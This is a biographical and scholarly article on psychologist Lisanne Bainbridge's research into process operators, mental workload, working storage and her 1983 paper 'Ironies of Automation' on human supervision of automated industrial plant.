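# Lisanne Bainbridge: her research on process operators, mental workload and automation

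## Training at Oxford and the steelworks study, 1962–1974

Lisanne Bainbridge is a British cognitive psychologist who studied how people control industrial plant and other complex systems that keep changing while the operator is thinking. Her field is human factors, or ergonomics, which studies how people work with equipment and how to design equipment to suit them. She is known mainly for "Ironies of Automation", a five-page 1983 paper about how automation affects the people left in charge of it. By her own account, her ideas about how operators think came from an earlier study of men sharing out electricity among steel furnaces.

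### Process operation as a kind of work

A process operator runs a continuous or staged industrial process, such as steel melting or paper making, usually from a control panel. In the 1960s most research on human control dealt with pilots and car drivers. Psychologists simulated their tasks in the laboratory. These tasks required continuous movement, at speeds where the limits of the human body determined much of a person's performance.

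Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, argued that running an industrial process is different work. In the task she studied, people touched the controls nine or ten times an hour on average, so manual speed hardly mattered. The important skill was attending to several changing things in turn and combining them into a decision. A plant has many variables, which may interact in ways that nobody fully understands, and there can be more than one strategy for controlling them. Some operators hold a process steady while the raw materials vary, while others take it through a series of phases, each with its own correct conditions.

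The effects of an operator's actions also appear late. In a paper mill that her colleague John Beishon studied, a change at the first stage of paper making showed in the finished product four minutes later and 50 yards away. To learn what their actions did, operators there had to connect events that were far apart in time and space, and they had to spend time walking to check distant readings.

By 1974 automatic controllers already ran many such plants, and Bainbridge conceded that one might call manual control a dying craft. But companies still kept operators to watch the automatic equipment and deal with situations nobody had programmed it to handle. Psychologists did not yet know enough about the operators' work to design good control panels, plan training, or even say when manual control would be good enough.

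### Crossman's group

From 1962 to 1964 Bainbridge was one of three research assistants to the psychologist Ted Crossman at Oxford. The others were Beishon and John Cooke, both mature students with earlier careers. Her own recollections are the source for this and for her work there.

Crossman's career is better documented. *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman* (Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019) traces it from a doctorate in engineering production at Birmingham to a lectureship at Reading, then to Oxford in 1962 and Berkeley in 1964. His Berkeley colleagues, in the University of California's *In Memoriam Edward R. F. W. Crossman*, remembered him as a pioneer of ergonomics. He published very little, which Bainbridge attributes to his always caring more about the next idea than about writing up the last. One of his most cited papers, given as a talk in 1963, was published only in 1983, through another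 psychologist's efforts.

The group mixed laboratory experiments with fieldwork. In the laboratory, Crossman and Cooke had people control the temperature of a water bath that responded slowly. Ian Umbers reviewed this work in a doctoral thesis at Aston University, *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems* (1976). Umbers reported that people who had first heard a scientific account of the apparatus controlled it markedly worse than people who had heard nothing. Cooke also asked his subjects to think aloud, and they spoke much more about what was going to happen than about what had happened.

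In the field, the group watched paper-mill operators to find out how often they looked at each source of information. Bainbridge followed the operator around, writing down everything he did and all the information he had access to. Crossman, Cooke and Beishon could use such records to predict, with some success, how often operators looked at each variable from how fast it fluctuated.

After Oxford she kept working with Beishon. They and others wrote a 1966 study of a boiler control room in the steel industry, and in 1967 she published a mathematical model of a controller that predicts. By 1971 she was in the psychology department at the University of Reading, where Crossman had once taught. She described herself as a junior member of staff there. The University of Bristol awarded her PhD in 1972 for a thesis on the furnace study. Her first degree and the dates of her appointment at Reading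 are undocumented.

### The furnace task

Beishon organised the furnace study. He had just finished a study in a bakery, where one ovenman looked after three continuous ovens and switched between about eight routines. The British Iron and Steel Research Association paid for the new work, and the United Steel Companies provided facilities in Sheffield.

The steelworks had five electric-arc furnaces. Each went through a sequence of stages lasting about five hours in all, and at any moment the furnaces would probably all be at different stages. The power controller only shared out the electricity, while a second operator looked after the steel making. The controller's job existed because the electricity board capped how much the works could use in each half-hour. Exceeding the cap brought severe financial penalties, but using less than the cap meant making less steel.

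The cap was an average of 50 MW over the half-hour. (The 1974 paper gives 50 MW and an earlier one gives 50 MWh, but both treat a steady 50 MW as exactly right, which comes to 25 MWh over half an hour.) In practice, the controller could not hold the total at 50 MW. Some stages took a great deal of power, others between a sixth and a third as much, and some none. The controller could set each furnace only to 0, 50, 75 or 100% of the power its current stage required. Cutting the supply spoiled the steel at some stages and did no harm at others.

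Bainbridge (1971), in *The Influence of Display type on Decision Making*, distinguished two ways for a controller to judge whether power use is too high. The simple way is to compare present usage with 50 MW. The better way is to work out a corrected target by dividing the energy still available by the time left.

An illustration with invented numbers shows why neither is enough. Suppose the furnaces are drawing 56 MW, and one of them, which takes 18 MW, will finish its stage after 20 minutes and then draw nothing. If the controller leaves everything alone, the works uses 56 MW for 20 minutes and 38 MW for 10:

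(56 × 20 + 38 × 10) / 30 = 50 MW

No cutback is needed, but only someone who knows that a furnace is about to stop can see this. A beginner who looks only at the present sees an excess of 6 MW and removes it at once, say by turning a furnace that needs 24 MW down to 75%. When the other furnace stops, the beginner restores the power. The average for the half-hour is then 46 MW, so the works has left 2 MWh of its allowance unused and run a furnace at reduced power for 20 minutes. The corrected target makes the excess look even larger. After ten minutes the furnaces have used 9.3 of the 25 MWh, which leaves an average of 47 MW for the remaining time, so usage appears to be 9 MW too high.

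### From speech to routines

Bainbridge's subjects, experienced steel men and university students, did this job on a computer simulation of the melting shop. The computer logged the displays and control settings once a minute. The two groups hardly differed on measures of control alone, and because there were so few actions per hour, she could learn little from the log about how anyone had reached a decision. So the experimenters had the subjects think aloud, recorded them, and transcribed the recordings into what are called verbal protocols.

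She cut each protocol into phrases and sorted them into eleven types, such as statements of present power usage, statements of a furnace's current stage, predictions, and choices of action. She then grouped neighbouring phrases that concerned the same thing and drew each group as a flow diagram like those programmers used. The diagrams also included steps that the operator had not spoken. For example, an operator who read out the energy used and then stated how much was left must have done a subtraction. She wrote these unspoken steps in lower case and the spoken ones in capitals. Where several groups gave much the same diagram, she treated them as one routine that the operator was reusing, perhaps on a different furnace.

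About a dozen routines covered most of what people said. Each one found a particular piece of information, which she drew as a box at the head of the routine. The operator ran the routine only if the box was empty or out of date; otherwise he could use the value it held. The contents of the boxes at any moment were the operator's working storage, a concept she developed later in the 1970s.

The order of the routines was harder to explain, because operators almost never said why they switched from one activity to another. Bainbridge examined all these switches and searched by trial and error for the smallest set of circumstances that would account for them.

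Umbers judged this the most detailed analysis of an operator's behaviour to date, and noted her claim to have accounted for 80% of the protocol. That figure measures how well the routines fit the speech she had derived them from. The main flow diagrams also describe only one man, an experienced melting-shop manager she called S22. They show in detail how he did the job but do not establish how typical he was.

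### What the controllers did

S22 alternated between reviewing the furnaces when power usage was acceptable and choosing an action when it was not. During a review, he noted the stage each furnace had reached and what would come next. If a coming change would push total usage out of bounds, he chose his response in advance. After the review he chatted to the experimenter, and this seems to have been the only time he watched the power continuously. When usage was unacceptable, he first checked whether a furnace was about to change stage in a way that would correct the problem without his intervention. If none was, he went through his priorities for which furnace to cut.

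The operator did alternate between tasks. Sometimes the power changed significantly while he was busy with something else, and he mentioned it only when he had finished, sounding as if he had just noticed.

In both activities, the operator worked from coarse to fine. He took the most important facts about all the furnaces first, then the next most important, and checked the power at the end of each step. If he had to break off early, he still had a rough picture of the whole shop, which he would not have had if he had investigated each furnace fully in turn. After an outside interruption, such as a discussion of how much sugar he took in his tea, he could go back to the exact point where he had stopped. But when a change in the power made him switch activities, he began the new one without referring to the old.

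Much of the operator's thinking was prediction, and he kept the results in mind. He tried to know in advance which event would next change the power significantly and what he should do when action was next needed. As a result, he had often partly made a decision before it was needed.

The same habit produced errors. If the power jumped, he dealt with the jump first and looked for its cause later, so his idea of the next event could be out of date when he acted on it. He might also plan a cut for when a certain furnace changed stage, fail to revise the plan after another furnace changed first, and make a cut that was no longer necessary. Such an action looks senseless to anyone reading only the log, and Bainbridge argued that the protocol can be the only way to explain it.

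Beginners showed the same two activities but at first made no predictions, so they corrected errors only after these appeared, as in the illustration above. They slowly learned to allow for coming events. They reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage. Beginners also had trouble using a fact found for one purpose when they needed it for another. Some experienced operators were still poor at keeping their predictions up to date, and some subjects could work out the right action in increasing detail but not bring themselves to take it.

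S22 rounded figures from digital displays to whole numbers and calculated with them in explicit steps. He described dial readings only in terms such as too high or acceptable. Bainbridge suggested that he was judging the pointer's position directly, without turning it into a number. He chose 11 of his 12 actions without any spoken calculation. Early in the session his corrections were about half as large as the error, but they approached the right size by the end. He knew steel making well but was new to the power controller's job, and he was evidently adjusting his judgement as he went.

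These results led her to disagree with the usual models of human control, in which an equation or a table converts an error into a response. Such a model might describe how S22 chose the size of a correction, but that was a small part of what he did. He spent most of his effort keeping track of the state of the furnaces.

### Is thinking aloud evidence?

All of this depends on what people said, and many psychologists distrusted such reports. Karl Lashley wrote in 1923 that introspection could serve for a first survey, with objective measurement to follow, and this view was still common half a century later. Umbers lists several more specific worries that Jacques Leplat and André Bisseret raised after using verbal data with air-traffic controllers: attending to one's own thoughts may distort them, people are less likely to voice difficult thinking than easy thinking, and they may recite the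 approved procedure instead of the one they follow.

Bainbridge granted much of this in 1974. She wrote that a protocol is neither complete nor necessarily reliable, and that it leaves out decisions that have become habitual. She defended the method on the grounds that it yields information obtainable in no other way. She also said that it requires assuming a "non-distorting mapping" from thought to speech, and she offered no proof of that assumption.

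Most of what operators said was plain statement of fact, which she could compare with the computer's log of what the displays had shown at that minute. She could also test a suspected calculation against later behaviour. If nothing S22 did or said afterwards showed that he had the exact answer, she assumed he had never worked it out. These checks are good evidence that the men were reporting the task accurately. They test the reasoning between the facts only indirectly, and her account of why one activity followed another is inference throughout. In her thesis she accepted a modest role for the method, because she thought that collecting examples and making suggestions was all anyone could realistically achieve at that stage of the science.

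She returned to the subject in 1979 with a 26-page article, "Verbal reports as evidence of the process operator's knowledge", which the bibliography on her website, *References*, also lists as a 1981 book chapter. An account of what an operator knows is easier to test than an account of a train of thought, because someone else can try using it. Beishon had already proposed to test his account of the ovenman by seeing whether a novice could do the job with it. Duncan and Praetorius (1987) took a similar approach to rules for diagnosing faults that they had drawn from process operators. They expected words to distort what an expert knows, and looked to the use of the rules in training to show how much of that knowledge the rules had captured.

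Praetorius and Duncan also defended verbal reports by arguing that in everyday life people constantly ask one another about their actions, know that the answers are fallible, and ask more questions until the doubt is small enough. Bainbridge had deliberately avoided that kind of questioning in the furnace study. She thought that operators being interviewed can arrange their replies into an account of the job that does not match what they know about it.

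## Mental workload and working storage, 1974–1981

In the mid-1970s Bainbridge began studying how hard process operators' work is. Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person's thinking, relative to what that person can do. Designers wanted to predict it so they could tell, before building a system, whether an operator would cope. Many researchers took their ideas about it from the study of physical work.

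A person who shovels more coal uses more energy, and a physiologist can measure both. By analogy, a harder mental task should put more load on a person, who should feel the load and perform worse as it approaches their limit. In 1971, the researcher Luczak expressed this analogy as an equation in which mental capacity was the ratio of "strain" (the effect on the person) to "stress" (the load from the task), so measuring any two of the three would give the third.

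### Several ways to do one job

Bainbridge (1974), in *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load*, rejected the analogy with physical work. She distinguished between the demands of the task, the person's capacity, the mental work the person does, and the performance that results. Work and performance rise together in physical tasks, but they need not in mental ones, because people can often choose between strategies that give equally acceptable results for different amounts of thinking.

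In one example, from her furnace study, operators had three main methods of judging how far power usage was off target. The more elaborate methods made no observable difference to how well operators met the main requirement. Much of her other evidence came from French studies of air-traffic control by Jacques Leplat and his colleagues and former students.

Leplat and André Bisseret had studied area controllers, who look for aircraft that are going to come too close to one another. A paper strip gave each aircraft's height, speed and position. Some controllers grouped the strips by geographical sector and others by flight level. Leplat and Bisseret worked out the minimum number of comparisons and decisions each arrangement required, then compared the two arrangements in an experiment. Grouping by level took fewer steps and less time, and there was some evidence that it let controllers foresee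 conflicts earlier. But all the controllers were experienced and did the job adequately.

### Adding aircraft

Jean-Claude Sperandio studied approach controllers, who bring aircraft in to land, and showed that the same controllers change strategy as traffic increases. *Processes underlying human performance* (Bainbridge, 1998) gives the main figures. With one aircraft, controllers spent 18% of their time on the radio. With nine, they spent 87%, or just under 10% for each aircraft. At 18% each, nine aircraft would have needed 162% of a controller's time.

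Controllers saved some of this time by talking more efficiently. They paused less between messages, left out unimportant information, and had fewer but longer conversations with each aircraft, which reduced the number of openings and closings. They also changed how they handled the traffic as it increased. With few aircraft, a controller asked each one for its height, speed and heading and found it the shortest route to the runway. With many, the controller sent them all to a stack at a fixed point, from which they all approached in the same way. The two methods were equally safe, and controllers used only individual routing with three aircraft or fewer and only the stack with eight or more.

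Radio time is a poor measure of thinking, however. A controller with a single aircraft has little reason to be brief, so the 18% may overstate what one aircraft needs. Sperandio also found that controllers talked more when they used the stack method, though the talk was more routine. The claim that this method reduces mental work is based on its requiring the controller to know less about each aircraft.

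An example with invented numbers shows how such a change affects workload. Routing an aircraft individually takes 12 units of mental work, sending it to the stack takes 5, and the controller can sustain 45. The controller prefers individual routing and uses it for as many aircraft as the limit allows.

| Aircraft | Routed individually | Sent to the stack | Mental work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
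| 4 | 3 | 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 39 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

When traffic doubles from four aircraft to eight, the controller's mental work hardly changes, so a researcher who measured workload over this range would find almost no relation to traffic. At ten aircraft the controller has no less demanding method left and is overloaded. A controller who knew only individual routing would have been overloaded at four.

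People can choose how they work only where the job does not dictate the method. Air-traffic control must above all be safe, and there are many safe ways to do it, whereas pilots start up an aircraft in a prescribed order. A method that takes less effort may also have drawbacks that the main measure of performance misses. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, found that controllers under pressure relax quality standards they have set for themselves. Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, reported that people learned a more efficient way to handle high workload in a resource-management task, but that errors of complacency accompanied it.

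### Capacity and its measurement

In Bainbridge's model, two feedback loops affect which strategy operators choose. They compare their performance with what the task demands, and the mental work they are doing with what they can manage. A task becomes stressful when no strategy they know meets its demands with a manageable amount of mental work. Bainbridge admitted that psychologists knew "next to nothing" about how people make these comparisons.

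Capacity also varies. In simple laboratory tasks, performance rises to a maximum and then falls as demands increase, and it follows a similar curve as arousal increases. Bainbridge thought demands might affect capacity through arousal, but nobody had properly established whether arousal changes capacity itself or only the way people trade speed against accuracy.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had found in 1943 that tired people still carried out individual operations adequately, but in the wrong order or at the wrong time. They did not notice that their methods had changed or that their performance had become worse, so asking them how they were doing would not have revealed either change.

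Researchers had hoped to avoid these difficulties by measuring load from outside, through heart rhythm, blinking, or performance on a second task such as mental arithmetic. Bainbridge objected that body movement can distort the physiological measures and that a second task can interfere with the first. Both also tend to register load only once people are no longer coping easily, when they may already have changed strategy. She suggested that this was why the physiological measures had been so hard to validate. Researchers had assumed that each increase in task demands made the task harder for the person, which may not have been true.

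Later results are consistent with this suggestion but do not confirm it. In *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load*, Charles and Nixon (2017) compared blink counts with people's ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. In a tracking task, which involves following a moving target, blink counts correlated with every scale. When people monitored a system and managed resources at the same time, blink counts correlated only with the mental demand scale. Bainbridge's account would predict closer agreement in the tracking task, because tracking leaves little choice of method. But people also blink less when a task is visually demanding, which could explain the difference equally well.

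In his 1978 paper, Sperandio proposed that researchers could treat a controller's change of procedure as an indirect sign of load. Bainbridge wanted designers to allow for several strategies when predicting workload, instead of adding up times for one prescribed sequence. People who study real work, she wrote, know that "the operator never does what the designer intended". She also suggested a cruder method that ignores times and counts the operations in each strategy and the items a person must keep in mind. This would at least rank the strategies by difficulty.

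### What practice changes

In "Forgotten alternatives in skill and workload" (1978), Bainbridge argued that process operators improve because they learn how the plant behaves, and that this changes the decisions they have to make, so an expert does not simply go through the same steps as a beginner faster.

After acting on an error, a beginner waits and checks the result. If the plant is still off target, the beginner has to correct it and also choose a better action next time. An experienced operator knows which action suits which error and has less to check afterwards, so the job takes less mental work and leaves room for other tasks.

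A more difficult method can make the job easier. In the furnace study, most of the operators who had learned to predict still judged the error in rough categories, but the best controller could calculate rates of power use exactly, which removed the remaining doubt about whether to act. Bainbridge had already described this in 1974 as positive feedback, in which being good at a task helps people get better at it.

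The 1978 paper also suggested how people could choose between strategies. To keep the plant on target and their workload bearable, operators need to know what they could do, what state they are in, and what state is acceptable to them. Bainbridge later called such knowledge about one's own methods meta-knowledge, which covers how well each method meets the demands of the task and how much effort it takes. Sperandio's experienced controllers switched to the stack at lower levels of traffic than inexperienced ones did. This would be expected if they knew their methods better, but they may also have been better at predicting busy periods.

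Her explanation of breakdown follows from the same view of skill. Very high demands can put experienced operators in situations they have never met, where their knowledge of what to do no longer applies. They then have to work like beginners, trying something and correcting it. This takes more effort per decision, so they lose the advantage of experience when they have the most to do.

### What controllers keep in mind

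Counting the items that a strategy requires people to remember is useful only if psychologists know what people do remember. Bainbridge took up this question in 1975, in an unpublished report on air-traffic controllers and a book chapter on working storage. Hitch et al. (2024) recall in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that psychologists in the early 1970s widely regarded short-term memory as a verbal store. Such a store would hold a telephone number for someone about to dial it. People forget such material within about half a minute, and sooner if they have to think about something else.

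Bisseret had asked area controllers, after an hour's work, what they remembered about the aircraft they had been controlling. He tested trainees, newly qualified controllers and people with several years' experience. The experienced group recalled 33 items on average. Bainbridge pointed out that the usual estimate for short-term memory is about seven items or groups of items, and only two for a changing series of arbitrary items. When the number of aircraft rose from 5 to 11, experienced controllers remembered more aircraft and inexperienced ones fewer.

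Comparing 33 with seven exaggerates the difference, because a controller who connects several facts about two aircraft may be remembering them as one group. What the controllers remembered is better evidence. Flight level made up 33% of the items, position 31%, and the time of reaching a navigation point 14%. Controllers considered these facts in the same order when checking for conflicts. They also recalled aircraft in twos and threes by their relation to each other, such as one about to pass a certain point and another at a different level ten minutes behind. Many of their errors placed aircraft too far ahead, which suggests they were remembering predictions.

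Sperandio found that memory also depended on what a controller still had to do about an aircraft. Controllers most often remembered a single item about aircraft that were not in conflict and not yet in radio contact. They remembered most about aircraft in conflict when they had chosen an action but not yet taken it, recalling more than six items for over half of these aircraft. Once they had acted, they usually remembered four or five items.

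Bainbridge acknowledged that people remember best what they have thought about often or recently, and that this could explain some of these findings. But it does not explain why controllers recalled relationships between aircraft instead of the figures on the strips. She concluded that working storage holds the results of doing the task. Bainbridge (1983) wrote that operators keep in mind predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than holding raw data the way one holds a telephone number. Controllers speak of "losing the picture" as a whole, never bit by bit. She took this as anecdotal evidence that the results form a connected structure, the overview.

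### Boxes and routines

The 1975 chapter showed how to include working storage in a description of thinking. Ordinary flow diagrams show the steps a person takes but not what the person already knows at each step. To show this knowledge, Bainbridge used the box she had drawn at the head of each routine in the furnace study. The box holds the routine's last result for reuse.

Suppose a power controller has to decide whether to cut the supply to a furnace. The decision depends on when power usage will next change. If the box for this prediction holds an up-to-date value, the controller uses it. If not, the controller runs the prediction routine, which requires the stage each furnace has reached. Those stages have their own boxes, which the controller can fill from a display. The new prediction then goes into its box, and other routines can use it until it is out of date.

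With this notation, one description can explain why two controllers looking at identical displays act differently, for example because one already has the prediction and the other must work it out. A box can also have several routines, such as an exact calculation and a rough judgement, so the notation covers the choice of strategy. It also shows one way experience reduces mental work, since beginners in the furnace study had trouble reusing a fact they had originally found for another purpose.

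Bainbridge had inferred the boxes from what operators said, and in the chapter she called for stronger evidence, taken directly from behaviour, that people store the main items for longer periods. Even so, she later made the box the basic unit of a general model of complex thinking, in *Building up behavioural complexity from a cognitive processing element*.

### Equations or routines

Engineers already had models of human operators, borrowed from control theory. In "Mathematical equations or processing routines?" (1981), Bainbridge explained that these were attractive because the methods were sophisticated and well understood, and gave good approximate descriptions of people making continuous corrections in fast tasks such as flying. She accepted that for many purposes in such tasks, it did not matter that the equations were inadequate as psychology. Predictions of how often people look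 at an instrument, like those Crossman's group had made in the paper mill, also work well when the readings change at random, as in straight and level flight.

She objected to extending this approach to slow, complex processes such as steel making and power generation. An equation can represent a quantitative change, such as doing the same thing faster or less accurately, but not a change of method. An engineer could write one equation for individual routing, another for the stack and a rule for switching between them, but finding the rule would require studying how controllers think. Bainbridge proposed describing the thinking itself, as a set of goals with several possible routines for reaching each.

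Her alternative was weakest at predicting how people would use equipment that did not yet exist. She had conceded in 1974 that nobody can tell from a task alone what methods people will use, and that researchers have to watch them to find out. She also complained that her colleagues were complacent about flow diagrams and had hardly tested them. In one encouraging test, Leplat and Bisseret found that the longer the path through their diagram for a type of conflict, the longer controllers took to resolve it. In her introduction to the online copy of the 1974 paper, Bainbridge wrote that she suspected there was still a big gap between the practical techniques, which give only a rough estimate, and what theorists would like them to include.

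## "Ironies of Automation" and the University College London years, 1982–1991

By the time "Ironies of Automation" appeared in 1983, Bainbridge had moved from Reading to the psychology department of University College London (UCL). Her papers give only a rough date for the move, since she used Reading's address on an unpublished report in 1975 and UCL's on the 1983 paper. By her own account she retired in 1992, but she still used the UCL address in August 1995.

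### From conference talk to journal

In August 1980 a NATO symposium met at Roskilde in Denmark to discuss how people notice and diagnose failures in the systems they run. Its organisers published the papers in Rasmussen and Rouse's *Human Detection and Diagnosis of System Failures* (1981), which included Bainbridge's case for describing operators by routines instead of equations. She relied heavily on the symposium for her next paper, in which seven of the 30 references are to chapters in the book and another is to a talk from the meeting.

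She presented the new paper in September 1982 at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany. *Automatica*, a journal for control engineers, received it on 16 December and a revised version the following May. The journal published it later in 1983 as a five-page "Brief Paper", with the last page almost entirely references.

Bainbridge says on her website that none of the papers posted there were peer reviewed. Most were invited, but she calls "Ironies of Automation" "that lowest of the low - an uninvited conference presentation". According to a footnote in the journal, an editor, A. Sage, recommended the revised version for publication. Both could be true, since an editor can accept a paper without sending it to referees. The revision suggests that someone at the journal read the paper closely enough to ask for changes.

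### The tasks designers leave

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what people would expect. Engineers automated plants to replace human control, planning and problem solving, but she argued that the more advanced the control system, the more may depend on the remaining operator.

Designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient try to remove them. But designers also make errors, which Bainbridge believed were a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

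Designers also leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have thought much about how to support the person doing them. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either call someone more experienced or take over.

Operators need practised control skills to take over manually. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, whereas a beginner's output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that these skills fade without use, especially the sense of how large a correction to make and when. A once-skilled operator who has since only watched the plant may therefore control it like a beginner.

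A simple case with invented numbers shows how the swings arise. A tank is at 90 degrees and should be at 100. Each unit on the control adds one degree, but the effect shows only after two minutes. A practised operator adds ten units and waits. An operator who has lost the feel for the delay looks every minute and corrects the whole of the error on the display:

| Minute | Reading | Change to the control |
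|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | +10 |
| 1 | 90 | +10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | −10 |
| 4 | 110 | −10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 90 | +10 |

The temperature will keep swinging between 90 and 110 as long as the operator works this way. In minute 3, a reading of 110 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean a fault in the plant or an earlier overcorrection. Each extra correction adds to the workload. The automatic system has probably handed over because something is wrong, so the operator may also need to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

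Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge of the plant, and she expected this knowledge to fade too. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop this kind only by acting on it and seeing what happens. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace such experience. Former manual operators monitored many automated plants of the time, so the companies relied on skills that the next generation would never acquire.

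Even an expert needs an overview of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information. This part of the argument came most directly from Bainbridge's own research on working storage.

### Watching a machine that decides better

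Bainbridge pointed out that if a company gives the seemingly easier job of monitoring to an unskilled person who calls the supervisor when necessary, the supervisor will be out of practice as well. She also cited laboratory studies of vigilance, such as those Norman Mackworth reported in 1950, to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. So an automatic alarm must do the basic monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

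An operator who did stay alert would still have to know how the process should behave. Knowing this is hard in a batch process, where the right values change from one phase to the next, and may require special training or displays.

Judging a computer's decisions is harder still. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

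Bainbridge also thought that monitoring automated processes was bad for the operators, because the job was very boring but carried great responsibility, and gave them no chance to acquire the skills it required. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Skill also gives workers status, and she suggested that people whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted on high pay because it was the last sign of status they had.

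Her evidence on health and satisfaction was a preliminary 1979 survey by Ekkers and colleagues, which correlated features of control systems with how operators felt. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was easy to control, whether by hand or with adequate automatic equipment. They reported more stress where the process changed quickly. These correlations are evidence against bad control systems more than against automation itself.

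### Remedies and their limits

Bainbridge summed up the problem as a paradox in which automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the process can do. In the first part of the paper, she discussed remedies that leave people monitoring and taking over. She said the right choice would depend on factors such as how fast the plant changes, how often it fails and how much it costs to stop.

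Bainbridge recommended alarms wherever someone must notice a rare event quickly, and if necessary alarms on the alarms. Without them, nobody could find the right part of a large plant. But a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, so operators would also need some analysis of what the alarms mean.

Displays can help by showing the values a process should have. In a batch process these values change over time and the computer would have to generate them, but Bainbridge noted that a computer able to do that could also do the monitoring. Operators used to such a display might also be unable to cope if it failed in an emergency. She reported a suggestion by Jervis and Pope, of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, to wire the main displays directly to the plant and keep computer displays for numerical detail.

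An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it can no longer do so. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements in the variables and to fail obviously. Human performance declines gradually under strain, which engineers often counted as an advantage over machines, but she did not want computers to copy this because a gradual decline is hard to spot. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient.

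Her advice on take-over depended on how much time there is:

- If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, the system should shut it down automatically.
- If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable.
- With somewhat faster failures, operators may gain time through responses they have practised until these are automatic. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the possible failures to cover every category. If there are too many actions for the time available, the machine should take some of them.
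- With failures that develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, even an operator with a full overview would be too slow. The plant then needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift to keep up operators' skill. Companies that found this laughable, she said, should provide simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel can train people to recognise faults that show in settled readings, if the operator has time to wait for the readings to settle. Faults that show as a change over time require a simulator with changing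 readings.

No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how a plant would behave during a fault they have predicted but never seen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility either, so the operator has to fill in the rest. She wrote that it was ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

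Operators practise controlling and thinking about the process during a normal day if the plant has frequent alarms, but not if it hardly ever needs them. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

### Computers as assistants

In the last part of the paper, Bainbridge considered an alternative in which people keep making the decisions and computers help. She rejected the usual method of dividing the work, the "Fitts list", which assigns people and machines the tasks each does best, because it leaves out how the two will work together and what will keep the person skilled and motivated.

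Bainbridge saw little sense in having a computer give instructions that an operator merely carries out, because the computer could drive a more reliable device directly. People who follow a computer's advice react more slowly, and their actions fit together less well than when they work out the sequence themselves. They also get no practice in thinking about the plant. She was more willing to let computers guard against errors, provided that they checked the effects of an action rather than the order of steps, since checking the order would assume that everyone uses the same strategy.

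Screens were replacing dials, and researchers hoped to fit each display to its user. Goodstein, for example, had proposed displays to suit the three types of behaviour in Rasmussen's skill-rule-knowledge scheme. Bainbridge objected that the same operator may react from habit at one moment and have to reason at the next, depending on how uncertain the situation is. A display matched to someone's general level could therefore confuse them, and asking for a different one takes effort when time is short. William Rouse had suggested that the computer might detect how the operator was thinking and change the display itself. She noted that he did not say how, and that nobody knew how confusing people would find displays that changed without their asking.

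She drew a further doubt from Fergus Craik's review of evidence that people remember material better the more they have thought about its meaning. A display so clear that operators take it in without thinking might therefore teach them little about the plant and leave them less prepared for unusual events. Bainbridge offered this as speculation and granted that such a display always supports fast reactions. She advised designers to keep one source of each basic type of information permanently in view and never to make people switch between screens in the middle of a decision. In 1991 she published a chapter on the problems of systems with many display formats.

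### How good is the evidence?

The paper's claims are unevenly supported. Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and the plant with the rebellious night shift is an anecdote. She cited several studies for the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but none for the claim that control skill fades with disuse, although much of her argument about take-over depends on it.

Some of the studies she cited favour automation. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but that in a cockpit simulator, with much more to attend to, they performed better with an autopilot. She took this to mean that computer help is most useful when workload is high. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather and similar conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling the situation. They planned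 more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think.

At Roskilde, by contrast, Ephrath had described a system that performed worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer's. In a 1972 study, H. W. Sinaiko noticed that people let a computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. If that is typical, people may refuse help when Ephrath and Young's result suggests it would be most useful. Bainbridge concluded only that designing computer help is complicated, and that operators must at least know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

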